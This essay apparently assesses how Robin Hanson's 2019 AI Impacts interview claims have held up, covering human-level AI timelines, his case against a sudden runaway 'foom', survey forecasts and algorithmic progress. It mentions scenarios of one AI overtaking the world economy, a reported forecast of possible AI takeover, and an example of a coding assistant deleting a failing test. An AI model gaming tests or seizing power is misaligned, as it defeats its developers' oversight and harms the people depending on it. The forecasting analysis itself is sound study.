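# Robin Hanson's 2019 AI Impacts interview: how its claims about AI have held up

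## What Hanson said in 2019 and how it can be scored

Robin Hanson is an economist at George Mason University who has written about the future of AI on his blog, Overcoming Bias, since the 2000s. He wrote in a 2012 post, *AI Progress Estimate*, that he had been an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993, first at Lockheed and then at NASA Ames. Asya Bergal and Robert Long interviewed him on 5 September 2019 for AI Impacts, a research group that studies when advanced AI might arrive and what would follow. AI Impacts published the interview on 13 November as *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, with the audio, a lightly edited transcript and the interviewers' summary.

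Three years before the interview, DeepMind's program AlphaGo had beaten one of the world's best Go players. In February 2019 OpenAI had announced GPT-2, a neural network that was trained to predict text and could write passable paragraphs. Its far larger successor, GPT-3, appeared in mid-2020 and persuaded many people that such networks would keep improving with size.

The interview was part of a series with people who were relatively optimistic that advanced AI would turn out safe. The others were Ernest Davis, Paul Christiano, Rohin Shah and Adam Gleave. In *Takeaways from safety by default interviews*, Bergal (2020) wrote that all of the interviewees seemed to expect AI to develop without a sudden jump, so this did not set Hanson apart. When she announced the interview, Bergal (2019) was struck by how far off he put human-level AI, and she thought this explained much of his disagreement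 with people who worried about AI risk.

### Three claims and how they hang together

Hanson claimed that human-level AI was a very long way off. Human-level AI means AI that can do nearly all the work humans do, at least as well and as cheaply.

How Hanson's claims score depends heavily on the definition of human-level AI, which varies between sources. AI Impacts' *Human-Level AI* (2014) separates AI that matches a human at any cost from AI that does so at the price of human labour, and only the latter would replace people in the labour market. In its surveys of researchers, AI Impacts asks when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and tells respondents to think of feasibility, not adoption. FutureSearch, which tracks AI forecasts, used a narrower definition in 2026, as the point when most purely cognitive labour is automatable at better quality,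 speed and cost. AI could meet that definition while plumbers and nurses kept their jobs. Hanson's own usage is among the more demanding. In an Overcoming Bias post from about March 2018, he wrote of AI "powerful enough to replace most all human workers".

Hanson reached his long timeline mainly by taking the outside view, which means forecasting from how similar past cases turned out. His cases were earlier booms of excitement about AI and automation, which he placed in the 1930s, the 1960s and 1970s, and the 1990s. People had pointed to astonishing demonstrations in each one, and he saw no evidence that the boom under way in 2019 was different.

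Hanson claimed that AI was unlikely to arrive through foom, a sudden runaway in which one AI system improves so fast that it overtakes the rest of the world before anyone can respond. He described the standard case in a 2017 post on Overcoming Bias. A small team finds a big improvement in its system's design, the improved system quickly helps find several more, and within "hours to months" the team and machine are more powerful than the rest of the world economy. Foom is a stronger idea than recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI, which then helps build still better AI. If a hundred competing firms all used AI to improve their AI at about the same pace, that would be recursive self-improvement without foom.

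Hanson thought foom improbable because it requires progress to be unusually lumpy, meaning that it comes in a few large advances rather than many small ones. The speed of the best locomotive, which he cited from memory, rose fairly smoothly from about 1800, and the biggest jumps made up a small part of the total gain. The atomic bomb, by contrast, was a lump. In *How Lumpy AI Services?*, published on Overcoming Bias in February 2019, he distinguished the lumpiness of progress from the lumpiness of tasks, which concerns whether one large system will do a wide range of work or many specialised services will divide it up. A single chatbot that translates, programs and gives tax advice is a big lump of tasks, even if ten thousand small improvements went into it.

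Hanson's practical claim was that it was too early for much work on AI risk. Such work includes alignment, which means making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. For example, a coding assistant should repair a faulty program instead of deleting the test that it fails. The work also includes field building, which means training and funding researchers now so that a research community exists when it is needed. An example is paying for doctoral students in AI safety in 2019 in the hope of having experienced experts in 2035.

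The practical claim depends on the other two. Hanson gave two general reasons to put off work on any distant problem. People will know more later, and resources saved now will have grown by then. Working early makes sense only if it has some special advantage, and foom would provide one. If a runaway AI could appear at an unknown moment and nobody could influence it afterwards, all useful work would have to happen before that moment, which in practice means now. Hanson called this "a perfectly plausible argument given that scenario", but he rejected the scenario. He argued that if progress comes in small steps and the goal is far away, people will see it coming years ahead, with small failures to learn from, and can start serious work then.

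Neither premise is enough alone to justify waiting. If human-level AI is two centuries away on average but could arrive in one leap in any year, the chance of it arriving next year is half a percent, which Hanson conceded is "pretty high" for something so large. If progress is perfectly smooth but human-level AI is fifteen years away, the warning has already begun, and the advice to wait no longer applies.

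A reader commenting on the AI Impacts transcript objected that gradual progress doesn't guarantee warning. Hanson held that human brains differ from chimpanzee brains only by modest improvements, which happened to cross a threshold and make cultural evolution possible. Humans still came to dominate chimpanzees. A laboratory might likewise improve its system in small steps and cross a threshold with enormous consequences without noticing. To conclude that smooth progress would bring warning, Hanson also needs to assume that people can see such thresholds coming. I think this is a good objection, and Hanson's own 2017 description of foom leaves room for it, since it allows for a "large natural threshold effect" in place of a brilliant new design.

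### What is in the transcript and what is in the summary

The line people remember, that human-level AI is "a century, perhaps multiple centuries" away, is Bergal's wording in the announcement. The interviewers' summary uses the slightly more guarded "probably at least a century". Hanson says neither in the transcript. Long reminded him of a 2012 calculation that had suggested at least a century to go at current rates of progress, and asked whether that was still roughly his timeline. Hanson replied that there is a median estimate, a mean estimate and a probability per unit of time, and that the real dispute was over the chance of "an early surprise". He did not answer yes or no or name a date.

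The median is the date by which arrival is as likely as not. The mean is the average over all possible dates, so a few very late ones make it later. The chance per year is the probability of arrival in a given year if it has not happened yet. Hanson used a mean of two centuries as a hypothetical, not as his forecast. If the chance per year is constant, that mean implies a chance of one in 200 each year, a median of about 138 years, and about a 3.4% chance of arrival within the first seven years. But Hanson thought a constant chance would give "too high an estimate" for the early years. If progress is less lumpy, the likely dates cluster around the mean, and he spoke of arrival taking perhaps 10% less or 10% more time. With the same two-century mean, that gives a window of 180 to 220 years and next to no chance of arrival in the 2020s.

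The interview does support the century figure, though. Bergal later described Hanson's estimate to him as "at least a century or maybe centuries", and he defended the reasoning behind it without correcting her. Later in the conversation he was blunter than the summary, saying "It's just not soon. We're not close." He seems to have still held the 2012 view in outline but declined to restate it as a date.

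Hanson said the probability of foom was not zero, but that Eliezer Yudkowsky, his opponent in a 2008 debate on the blog, and others overestimated it. He gave no number of his own. He also said the right amount of work on AI risk is "not zero at any time", because somebody has to know enough about the problem to ask whether it is time to work on it. He was content for people to work on existing harms, such as deepfakes and automated hacking, and suggested that it might be time to build a tracking system that would show when to begin other work on AI risk.

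### What would change his mind

Bergal and Long both asked Hanson what evidence would move him. His answers are unusually concrete for this subject:

- **Large single innovations.** The "most obvious thing", he said, would be actual big innovations that made a big difference to how well a system performs. One example would not do. He granted that AlphaGo was a lump but thought it in line with seventy years of computing. In the March 2018 post on Overcoming Bias he had compared such cases to a single large earthquake, which should hardly alter anyone's estimate of how earthquakes are distributed. Two big lumps in a row would be stronger evidence, he wrote there, and so would an unusually unequal spread of citations in recent machine-learning research.
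- **Architectures that matter a great deal.** Hanson recalled from his own years in AI that researchers drew elaborate diagrams of their systems' overall design, while the good systems were good because someone had put in a lot of work. He proposed experiments that vary the design and the effort separately. If a better architecture improves performance by 10%, it is worth having and changes little about when AI arrives. If it improves performance by a factor of 10 or 100, one team could suddenly leave everyone else behind.
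- **A break in the trend of job automation.** Hanson had been studying O\*NET, a dataset covering about 800 categories of American jobs, each rated from one to five for how automated it was. About 25 mundane variables predicted half of the variation between jobs, that pattern had hardly changed in twenty years, and changes in automation had almost no effect on wages or the number of workers. A departure from this pattern would be a sign that something new was happening.
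- **A major structural difference between human and other primate brains.** He deferred to research that, as he read it, found much the same architecture in both. If biologists had missed a large difference, perhaps one behind the human talent for abstraction, that would suggest that intelligence can take big leaps.

Three of these four tests concern lumpiness, so they would miss AI that reached human level quickly through many small improvements, even though that would prove Hanson's long timeline wrong. The job data might reveal it, but late, because they record what employers have adopted rather than what machines can do. Hanson also acknowledged that the data do not separate AI from ordinary machinery. He briefly mentioned the measure best suited to fast, smooth progress, a list of hard problems with expert judgments of which ones AI can handle so far.

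### Scoring a forecast with most of its century left

Some forecasts can be scored within a few years. In August 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the *AI 2027* scenario, wrote an essay predicting what 2026 would look like. In 2026, the interviewer in Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026) went through the predictions and judged them "frighteningly accurate". A 2019 forecast that human-level AI is at least a century away can't be confirmed until 2119, though it would be proven wrong earlier if human-level AI arrived before then.

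Human-level AI, on the definition used here, had not arrived by December 2026, but this is only weak evidence for Hanson's view. Suppose one forecaster gives it a 2% chance per year, for a mean wait of fifty years, which is about the figure Bergal attributed to AI researchers. Another gives it half a percent, for a mean of two hundred. The first would have put the chance of seven years without it at 87%, and the second at 97%, so those seven years shift the odds in favour of the second by only about a tenth. Arrival by 2030 would be much stronger evidence the other way, since the first forecaster would have given it about a 20% chance and the second about 5%. It would count even more against the bunched version that Hanson preferred, which gives early arrival almost no chance.

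The premises can be checked now. Hanson said he would be "very surprised" to meet anyone with broad experience of AI who thought human-level AI was almost here. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Christiano, another interviewee in the series, was predicting very rapid progress very soon and a possible AI takeover within six to twelve months. His forecast shows that the agreement Hanson relied on in 2019 no longer holds, though one researcher's forecast does not show that human-level AI is near.

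Hanson's probabilities should be compared with what other people expected at the time. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored several groups of forecasters against eighteen months of progress. Forecasters with excellent records on geopolitics were among those who underestimated AI most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be too slow, and mostly only the heads of AI companies were too optimistic, by a little. Those forecasts date from around 2025, so they cannot show how a forecast from 2019 ranks. But they are a reason not to treat underestimating AI progress as an error peculiar to Hanson. An assessment of his forecasts should ask how much slower he expected progress to be than his contemporaries did, and whether his method caused the difference.

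Hanson could be wrong about when human-level AI arrives and still be right about how it develops. If it arrived in 2035 after fifteen years of steady and visible improvement, he would have been badly wrong about the distance but largely right about lumpiness. His advice has to be judged separately, by what early work on AI risk produced and what would have been lost by waiting. Even if he is right about the century, the advice could still have been bad if research begun in 2019 proved hard to replace later. Because he told people to wait until the signs appeared, whether the advice was good also depends on whether anyone could recognise those signs in time.

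## The claim that human-level AI was a century or more away

Hanson's long timeline rests on four premises: veteran researchers had seen only a small part of the necessary progress during their careers, researchers' shorter survey forecasts were unreliable, the boom of the 2010s looked like earlier ones, and computing power alone would not produce human-level AI. Only the first yields a numerical estimate.

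### The 2012 calculation

In August 2012 Hanson presented a paper at UAI, a conference on probabilistic methods in AI, and guessed that in the previous twenty years the field had covered "about 5-10% of the distance" from its starting point to human-level abilities, with no noticeable acceleration. A few colleagues who had been in the field that long roughly agreed.

If twenty years cover 10% of the distance to human-level AI, the full distance takes 200 years, with 180 left in 2012. If they cover 5%, it takes 400 years, with 380 left. Hanson himself concluded more loosely that it would take at least a century, and maybe a great many centuries, at current rates. In his 2016 book *The Age of Em*, he wrote that half of AI's subfields would need two to four centuries to reach human level. Broadly capable AI would probably take longer, because it needs most of the subfields.

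Until 2017 he kept asking researchers he met the same question and adding their answers to the post. Wendy Hall put progress in computer-assisted training at less than 1% of the way, Melanie Mitchell gave 5% for analogical reasoning, and Claire Cardie gave 20% for natural language processing. Boi Faltings said that programs for solving constraint problems had passed human level twenty years earlier. Hanson asked people to judge their field as it was conceived two decades before, so that they wouldn't pick out whatever had happened to go well. This is sensible, but it also hides any new method that makes the old division into fields obsolete.

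Hanson's sample was a weak point from the start. In a 2016 review of AI forecasts, Open Philanthropy gave "people Robin Hanson happened to ask" as an example of respondents not selected by objective criteria. According to Bayesian Investor, the blogger Scott Alexander complained that Hanson passed over better-validated surveys for informal ones that fitted his biases. Hanson defended his approach by saying that his question drew an outside view from the experts.

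AI Impacts later asked a larger group of researchers about fractional progress in its 2016 survey. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* applied the same arithmetic to both sets of answers, counting from 2020. The answers from Hanson's respondents implied that human-level AI was another 372 years away, while the 2016 answers implied 36 years. Answers from the 2016 researchers with at least twenty years in their subfield implied 142 years, which gives Hanson some support, since he had always said that long experience made people reliable. But these researchers had entered their subfields by 1996, well before neural networks took over much of AI.

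Both sets of answers also undermine the assumption of a constant rate of progress. When AI Impacts first tabulated Hanson's informal poll, in *Hanson AI Expert Survey*, only one respondent had noticed progress accelerating. Three of the four people he added from mid-2015 onwards said it had sped up in the previous two to five years. In the final count, 44% of his respondents said progress was accelerating, compared with 67% in the 2016 survey.

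The forecast date depends far more on acceleration than on the exact distance covered. Suppose AI had covered 7.5% of the distance to human level by 2012. At a constant pace, it would get there around 2259. If the yearly pace doubled every ten years from 2012, it would arrive around 2054, and if the pace doubled every five years, around 2038. Nobody measured such doublings, but the example shows that the veterans' figures are little help in predicting the date when the pace is uncertain.

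### What a two-century wait implied for the 2020s

If human-level AI has a constant 1 in 200 chance of arriving each year, which matches Hanson's hypothetical mean of two centuries, the probability that it arrives within *n* years is 1 − 0.995ⁿ. That is about 4.9% for the ten years of the 2020s and 9.5% for twenty years. In the steady version, where the likely dates cluster around the mean, both probabilities are practically zero.

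The steady version depends on a good idea of the distance to human-level AI as well as on smooth progress, as Hanson acknowledged. He said that even with smooth progress, someone with no idea how close AI is would face a "relatively random" arrival date. He thought people were better informed than that and could "roughly guess that we're not almost there". The interviewers' summary nearly reverses this point by listing ignorance of the exact distance among the reasons to think that AI is not five years away.

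A little doubt about the distance restores much of the probability of early arrival. Someone who accepts the steady version but sees a one-in-ten chance that the true distance is a tenth of the estimate should put about 5% on arrival within twenty years, roughly half of what the constant chance gives. The near-zero figure is therefore no more reliable than the evidence about distance, which was mostly the informal poll.

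### What AI researchers forecast

Hanson knew that researchers asked directly about human-level AI usually answered "40, 50 years," but he put little trust in that answer. He drew on construal-level theory, a psychological account of how people think about near and distant things. According to the theory, people thinking abstractly trust simple theories and overlook messy details. For example, they will confidently predict a happy marriage but be much less sure about next week with a particular partner. Hanson thought a researcher who had spent twenty years on one hard problem would know the obstacles and should be a better guide.

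His evidence was that researchers gave dates about twice as far off when a survey asked about jobs. The actual gap was larger. AI Impacts' surveys asked when machines would be able to outdo human workers at every task, and separately at every occupation. These are the dates by which the researchers, taken together, gave even odds:

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
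| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

Both questions concern feasibility, and an occupation consists of tasks, so the date for occupations should not be later than the date for tasks. Yet the predicted wait for occupations was 2.7 times as long in 2016 and nearly four times as long in 2023, so Hanson's complaint was a good one and still holds.

The inconsistency doesn't show which date is wrong, though. Hanson sided with the later one, but his own preferred question proved just as unreliable, giving 36 or 372 years depending on who answered. In 2026, a commenter on *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* who had looked into several such surveys described one case where a question's wording changed the result by a factor of 750,000. Relying heavily on any of these numbers, including the veterans', would be rash.

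Hanson looks less eccentric when compared with the occupations column. He defines human-level AI in terms of replacing workers, and by that measure AI researchers in 2016 expected it to take 122 years. He was far from the mainstream only if the tasks question is the right comparison. On that question, the 2023 respondents also gave a 10% chance by 2027, whereas a constant chance of 1 in 200 per year gives about 2% over the same four years. Hanson said the real dispute was about this kind of "early surprise", and he and the researchers did differ on it.

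### The comparison with earlier booms

Hanson discussed the history of AI booms again on 24 November 2022, six days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, in the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Robin Hanson on Predicting the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. He said that excitement about AI and automation returned roughly every thirty years, and that the world was now "more toward the tail end" of the latest wave, or at least past its peak.

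Hanson was clearly wrong about the boom, though not necessarily about how far off human-level AI is. He still expects the boom-and-bust cycle to continue, but now puts the end of this boom later. In *AI Is GPT, & GPTs Go Slow* (Overcoming Bias, about 2025), he listed stock-market booms that ended around 1929, 1973 and 2000, and expected the current one to end "soon". "GPT" here stands for general-purpose technology, the economists' term for inventions such as steam power and electricity that spread through the whole economy.

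Even if every past forecast of imminent change was wrong, that would not show that human-level AI is a century away. Hanson said on the podcast that if people had wrongly forecast imminent change five times, the chance that they were right this time was "maybe no more than one in five". That is a reason to doubt anyone who is sure that AI is about to arrive, but a ceiling of 20% is far above the near-zero chance in his steady version. A crash in AI shares would not settle the matter either. The dot-com crash of 2000 ruined many investors, but the internet later had the large effects that Hanson's post describes.

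On the podcast he also proposed a more direct test: if language and image generators were about to cause a big change, customers would be paying for them. Hanson had bet his colleague Alex Tabarrok that products like GPT-3 would bring in less than a billion dollars over about ten years, and he said the odds on the forecasting site Metaculus were about even. Lee reports in *17 predictions for AI in 2026* that by late 2025 OpenAI expected more than $13 billion in revenue for that year alone, and Anthropic about $4.7 billion.

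Hanson lost the bet badly on the terms he described, with most of the decade left. He had said beforehand that a billion dollars is tiny in the world economy, so he can lose the bet without conceding that there is a revolution. But he chose commercial demand as the most straightforward sign to look for, and he underestimated it by more than a factor of ten.

### Computing power, insects and a change of regime

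Bergal told Hanson that many short timelines came from extrapolating computing power. He answered that computers had passed the processing power of a cockroach's brain long ago, and a mouse's more recently, but still couldn't do what either animal does.

Long cited Christiano's guess that AI was already at about the level of insects, and asked whether a program that did some of the mental tasks of bees would count. Hanson wanted an artificial insect that could survive in a complicated world, simulated if necessary, with predators and parasites. He said a program that did only the bee dance would be "cute". He compared a brain to a program with 100,000 lines of code that spends 90% of its time in 100 of them. In a brain, those 100 lines would fill 90% of the volume, so a scientist could understand nearly all of the tissue and still not understand the other 99,900 lines, which deal with rare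 situations.

Hanson was right that hardware alone is not enough, but he also saw how computing power might be. If a machine-learning system like those of 2019 could "basically do everything, if only it were big enough", then nobody would have to write the 99,900 lines, because training would find them.

This is broadly what happened with large language models, neural networks that developers train to predict text and then train further to answer questions and carry out tasks. GPT-3 had over a hundred times as many parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, as GPT-2. Econlib's *Learning the Bitter Lesson in 2026* summarises the principle behind this, computer scientist Richard Sutton's observation that general methods that use more computation have beaten methods that rely on human expertise. Hanson may still be right that intelligence consists of many specialised tools, but he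 was wrong to expect researchers to have to work out most of them one by one.

The insect test also assumed that machines would gain abilities in the same order as animals, which they haven't. Abstract reasoning is often easier for machines than the perception and movement that come naturally to animals, an observation known as Moravec's paradox after the roboticist Hans Moravec. The failure to build an artificial cockroach was therefore good evidence about robots but poor evidence about how well machines could do mathematics or programming.

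Hanson said that past rates of progress are a good guide only while AI remains in a similar "regime", with the same kinds of problems, tools, people and incentives. The tools changed most. The demonstration that impressed him most at the 2012 conference was a specialised system that wrote sentences about simple videos, and human judges rated only 26.7% of its sentences as true. A single general-purpose model now describes videos, translates and writes software. The incentives changed too. Developers began to spend so much on training that the computing power behind leading models grew much faster than chips improved. By Hanson's own condition, the rates that researchers remembered from 1992 to 2012 were no longer a safe guide.

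### Seven years of progress against the forecast

The steady version can be tested before two centuries have passed. It implies that in the seven years after the interview, AI should have covered about 3.5% of the distance that remained in 2019.

In 2019 the best-known language model could write passable paragraphs. In November 2026 an AI-assisted proof settled the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. METR, which evaluates AI models, rates the difficulty of such tasks by how long they take a human expert. On 14 January 2026 a METR employee made forecasts for the year. Only weeks later, the same employee wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that the forecasts about software already felt "much too conservative".

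Large gaps also remain. In November 2026, the research group Epoch AI reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six recent models met its standard for employees on any task from its own work. The models reused existing ideas, settled for first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. For *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, published the same month, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had language models control a simulated humanoid on ten tasks. The best model succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts.

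AI tends to be strongest where a computer can check the result, as with a formal proof or a program that must pass tests. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) includes that qualification in its title ("SWE" means software engineering). Much paid work has no such check, for example when an analyst has to judge which finding matters or a plumber has to reach a pipe.

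Whether AI has covered more than 3.5% of the distance depends on how distance is measured. That figure is far too low if the measure is the range of intellectual tasks that machines can do, but it may be too high if the measure is the share of human labour they have replaced. Hanson prefers economic measures like the second. In an undated contribution to a set of expert forecasts (*When will computers be smarter than humans*), he observed that human workers earn far more than machines do, machines far more than computers, and computers far more than AI. Together, OpenAI and Anthropic expected 2025 revenues of less than 0.02% of the world economy.

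This is in tension with his argument about general-purpose technologies. Steam, electricity and personal computers took decades to pay off because firms had to reorganise around them. If AI follows that pattern, its share of income will stay small for years after it has become very capable, so a small share can't show that very capable AI is far off. Hanson could answer that AI able to do a whole job cheaply would need much less reorganisation, and that its share of income would rise quickly. That is plausible for the last stage, but the share would then give people little warning.

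### What the job data show

The best economic evidence for Hanson is the O\*NET research he described in the interview. *Testing the Automation Revolution Hypothesis* (Scholl and Hanson, 2019) drew on 1,505 expert reports from 1999 to 2019. Pay, employment and other researchers' measures of vulnerability to automation explained about 15% of the variation in automation between jobs, while the 25 most predictive job features explained about 55%. The strongest predictor was whether equipment speed sets the pace of work.

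The study also found no significant rise in average automation. However, Overcoming Bias' *Automation* acknowledges that a large increase could have gone unnoticed if experts gradually raised their standard for what counts as highly automated.

Later evidence pointed the same way. In 2022 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics found little sign that job losses were speeding up in the occupations that writers on automation most often call doomed. In May 2025 Hanson added a note to the Overcoming Bias post *No Recent Automation Revolution*, saying that his co-author Keller Scholl had told him five more years of data did not change the results much. This is a success for Hanson, because many commentators had predicted an automation revolution in those years, and he checked and found none.

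But language models would mostly bring a different kind of automation from the kind he measured. In *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, Schaal (2025) scored 19,000 O\*NET tasks for exposure to AI. Management, science and engineering were the most exposed, and maintenance, farming and construction the least. If AI starts to change work on a large scale, the speed of equipment should matter less in Scholl and Hanson's model and features of office work should matter more. Their method is therefore useful for detecting such a change, but an update that runs to about 2024 can't show whether the agents of 2026 have caused one.

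### What Hanson has said about timing since 2019

On the 2022 podcast, Hanson said that when he tried to extrapolate past trends, he "got predictions of several centuries". *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a critic's reply from about 2023, quotes him as expecting the world economy to enter a phase of much faster growth "sometime in the next few centuries".

Hanson gave a specific date in *When will computers be smarter than humans*, which seems to be from about 2023, since it treats GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E as current news. He put his median for human-level AI at roughly 2150, with wide uncertainty. He was "pretty sure" it would not come within thirty years and offered to bet on it. If the chance per year were constant, that median would imply about a 15% chance of human-level AI within those thirty years. His median falls between the dates AI researchers gave in 2022 and 2023 for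 the automation of all occupations. Hanson also thought emulations, computer models of particular human brains, were a bit more likely than language models to reach human level first.

In another post, Overcoming Bias' *Robots took most jobs insurance*, he proposed a way for workers to protect themselves. A fund of shares, bonds and property would be split into two kinds of claim. One pays out if the proportion of people in the labour force falls from above 35% to below 10% in under ten years, before a set date, and the other pays out otherwise. Workers would buy the first kind and investors the second, and the prices would show the market's estimate of the probability of such a collapse. Hanson estimated that insuring a $30,000 wage would cost about $300 a year if the annual risk were 1%, and about $150 if it were 0.5%. The proposal doesn't indicate that he had shortened his timeline, because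 he argued that the insurance is worth buying even when the risk is low, since it is then cheap.

By about 2025 he had shifted his emphasis from when human-level AI would arrive to how slowly AI would affect the economy. In *AI Is GPT, & GPTs Go Slow* he wrote that AI would take decades to noticeably affect economic growth or how many people work. He added that a falling population might halt innovation before AI transformed the economy.

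In 2026 a reader commented on Hanson's blog that he had previously thought human-level AI was decades or centuries away, but seemed to have changed his mind in two recent posts. Hanson apparently replied, "I said nothing about timescales here." The twelve posts he published between 18 September and 26 October 2026 were mostly about morality and cultural change, and neither they nor the reply gave a new date to replace 2150.

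## The claims that progress is gradual and a runaway AI unlikely

Hanson's case against a runaway AI goes back to his debate with Yudkowsky on Overcoming Bias in late 2008. They debated again in person in June 2011, and Yudkowsky's institute published the exchange as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Yudkowsky expected one AI to surpass everything else in "weeks or hours", while Hanson expected many AIs, their owners and the economy around them to improve together.

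Hanson's position combines four claims:

- Innovation comes mostly in small pieces.
- Intelligence consists of many partly general tools, not a few simple principles.
- No single project will pull far ahead of the others.
- AI will not improve itself explosively.

Some of these claims could be true and others false. For example, if AI depended on one simple principle that every laboratory knew, nobody would get far ahead. If AI systems could find small improvements fast enough, progress could be explosive without any big breakthrough.

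*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 LessWrong post, checked the two men's predictions from 2008 to 2013 and gave Hanson a slight lead. Readers disputed the scoring, and one commenter thought the post interpreted Hanson's predictions in ways he wouldn't have accepted. A later reviewer wrote that if people still seriously argue over how a prediction turned out, "it might have been astrology the whole time". An overall score also doesn't show how unevenly Hanson did across the four claims.

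### Whether progress comes in small pieces

Besides the locomotive records, Hanson's main evidence was citation counts. Most papers get few citations, and the most-cited papers account for a fairly small share of all citations. In his March 2018 post he pointed to a study in *Science* that divided each paper's citations by the average for its field and year. After this adjustment, citations in most disciplines followed the same curve. He told AI Impacts that even mathematics fits the pattern, despite its famous theorems. He also argued that a big idea usually needs many small ones to make it work, which smooths out progress.

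Yudkowsky thought that "about ten" insights separated the AI of the time from superhuman AI, and that perhaps only one or two of them were important. Hanson thought most tools need thousands of insights.

In the 2018 post, Hanson said that unusually uneven citations in recent machine learning would count against his view. Machine learning does have some very highly cited papers. Victoria Bela of the South China Morning Post reported that *Nature*'s 2025 analysis ranked a 2016 paper on ResNet, a design for very deep neural networks, as this century's most cited paper. It may become the most cited of all time by 2030. The paper on AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that helped start the deep-learning boom, came eighth, according to the University of Toronto's *Four papers authored by U of T scholars*.

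But a ranking of top papers can't settle the test, because it doesn't adjust for the size of the field. Suppose the average paper gets 10 citations in one field and 50 in another, and the top papers get 10,000 and 50,000. The second field would dominate the ranking, even though both top papers have a thousand times their field's average.

Hanson himself noted a deeper problem with the test, which is that researchers may cite papers according to their rank within a field, regardless of the size of the advance. Citations would then be equally uneven in every field, even if some fields advanced in leaps and others in small steps. Since the citation curve barely changes from one field to another, it is weak evidence for or against Hanson's view.

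His architecture test is better. The test is whether a better design can improve performance by a factor of 10 or more. The obvious candidate is the transformer, the network design that Google researchers published in 2017 and that nearly all large language models now use.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) analysed more than 200 test results for language models from 2012 to 2023. It estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months. It also estimated that the transformer reduced the computing power needed by a factor of about seven, with a range from about 3 to 46.

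Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, ran experiments to find where such savings came from. They removed improvements from a small transformer one at a time and found that most saved less than half the computing power. They then compared transformers of several sizes with LSTMs, an older type of network that processes text one piece at a time. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, from a factor of 8 at an easy performance target to 29 at a harder one. They estimated by extrapolation that it was about 77 with 2017 computing budgets and 352 with 2023 budgets.

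These are their estimates of the total savings by 2023:

| Source of the saving | Factor | Share of all doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Switching from LSTMs to transformers | 352 | 72% |
| Balancing model size and training data better | 3.7 | 16% |
| The other improvements they counted | 2.6 | 12% |
| All together | about 3,360 | 100% |

On these figures, the transformer is the kind of large innovation that Hanson said would change his mind. It accounts for nearly three-quarters of the total gain, a larger share than any jump in the locomotive records.

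The size of the jump is very uncertain. The largest LSTM in the experiments had about 20 million parameters, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes the study as "heroically extrapolating" across five orders of magnitude. Better-tuned LSTMs might also have narrowed the gap. Still, Gundlach and colleagues' estimates of the jump are far above Hanson's factor of 10 at both 2017 and 2023 computing budgets, while Ho and colleagues' central estimate is a little below it.

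Hanson partly acknowledged the point in *Foom Update*, an Overcoming Bias post from May 2022. He wrote that the new systems "suggest a substantial influence of architecture on system performance", though not obviously more than in earlier AI. In 2019 he had stressed how little architectures mattered.

He had also said that two big jumps in a row would be stronger evidence than one. The next candidate for a big jump after the transformer is the reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that this method improved models about as much as a tenfold increase in training computation would, though reasoning models cost more to run. A gain of that size would meet Hanson's threshold again, but the first reasoning models came seven years after the transformer, and he never said how close together the jumps had to be.

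Progress after 2019 looks more like what Hanson expected. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a published model recipe and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models using combinations of the two. Better data cut the computing power needed by a factor of 12, and better model recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. The data gains came largely from collecting more web pages and filtering them better.

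Patel and Han warn that careful filtering may matter less for large models, and that many model improvements mainly made large-scale training possible. Even so, their results suggest that one big architectural advance was followed by years of smaller gains. Hanson's general view allows for an occasional big advance, but he underestimated how much a single one could contribute.

### Many tools or a few principles

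Hanson argued that most of the value in industry, education and business lies in specific tools, and that the same should be true of intelligence. He thought people who expect a simple key to intelligence are picturing geniuses such as the mathematician John von Neumann. They assume he had five things that were better than other people's, when he could have had 100,000. Hanson granted that researchers might have found only small pieces because they had not yet reached the "mother lode", but he saw no good reason to believe one exists.

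Hanson and Yudkowsky both cited human evolution as evidence. Hanson argued that early humans differed from chimpanzees through modest improvements in watching others, copying them and controlling their hands, and that the knowledge they then accumulated made them powerful. Yudkowsky replied that other species had been around for millions of years longer and still lost out to humans because they lacked the right mental architecture. They therefore disagreed about whether a better-designed AI could do without most of what humanity has learned.

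In 2017 Yudkowsky cited DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero as evidence against Hanson's view. The program had reached superhuman strength at Go by playing against itself, without studying human games. Yudkowsky wrote that centuries of human Go knowledge had been "entirely discarded" and that the program had played better as a result. Hanson replied that he had always allowed for narrow tools that improve quickly without human knowledge. In the interview he also recalled an analysis that found Go programs had jumped ahead of the trend in performance over time, but not ahead of the trend in performance relative to computing power.

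Large language models are evidence for Hanson's view on this point, because their training starts with an enormous amount of human writing. He had predicted in the debate that the abilities of future superintelligences "will come mainly from vast mental content and computational resources". But he was badly wrong about how machines would get that content. He had praised Cyc, a project whose staff entered facts about the world by hand as logical statements, and expected serious AI projects to import its knowledge. Yudkowsky dismissed nearly all of Cyc as "bogus", and modern AI has not used it.

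AlphaGo Zero's method has since become more relevant. Patel and Han note that many of the gains of the last two years came from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems and training reinforces the approaches that work. Models now absorb human knowledge first and then improve through practice, so neither man's account is enough by itself.

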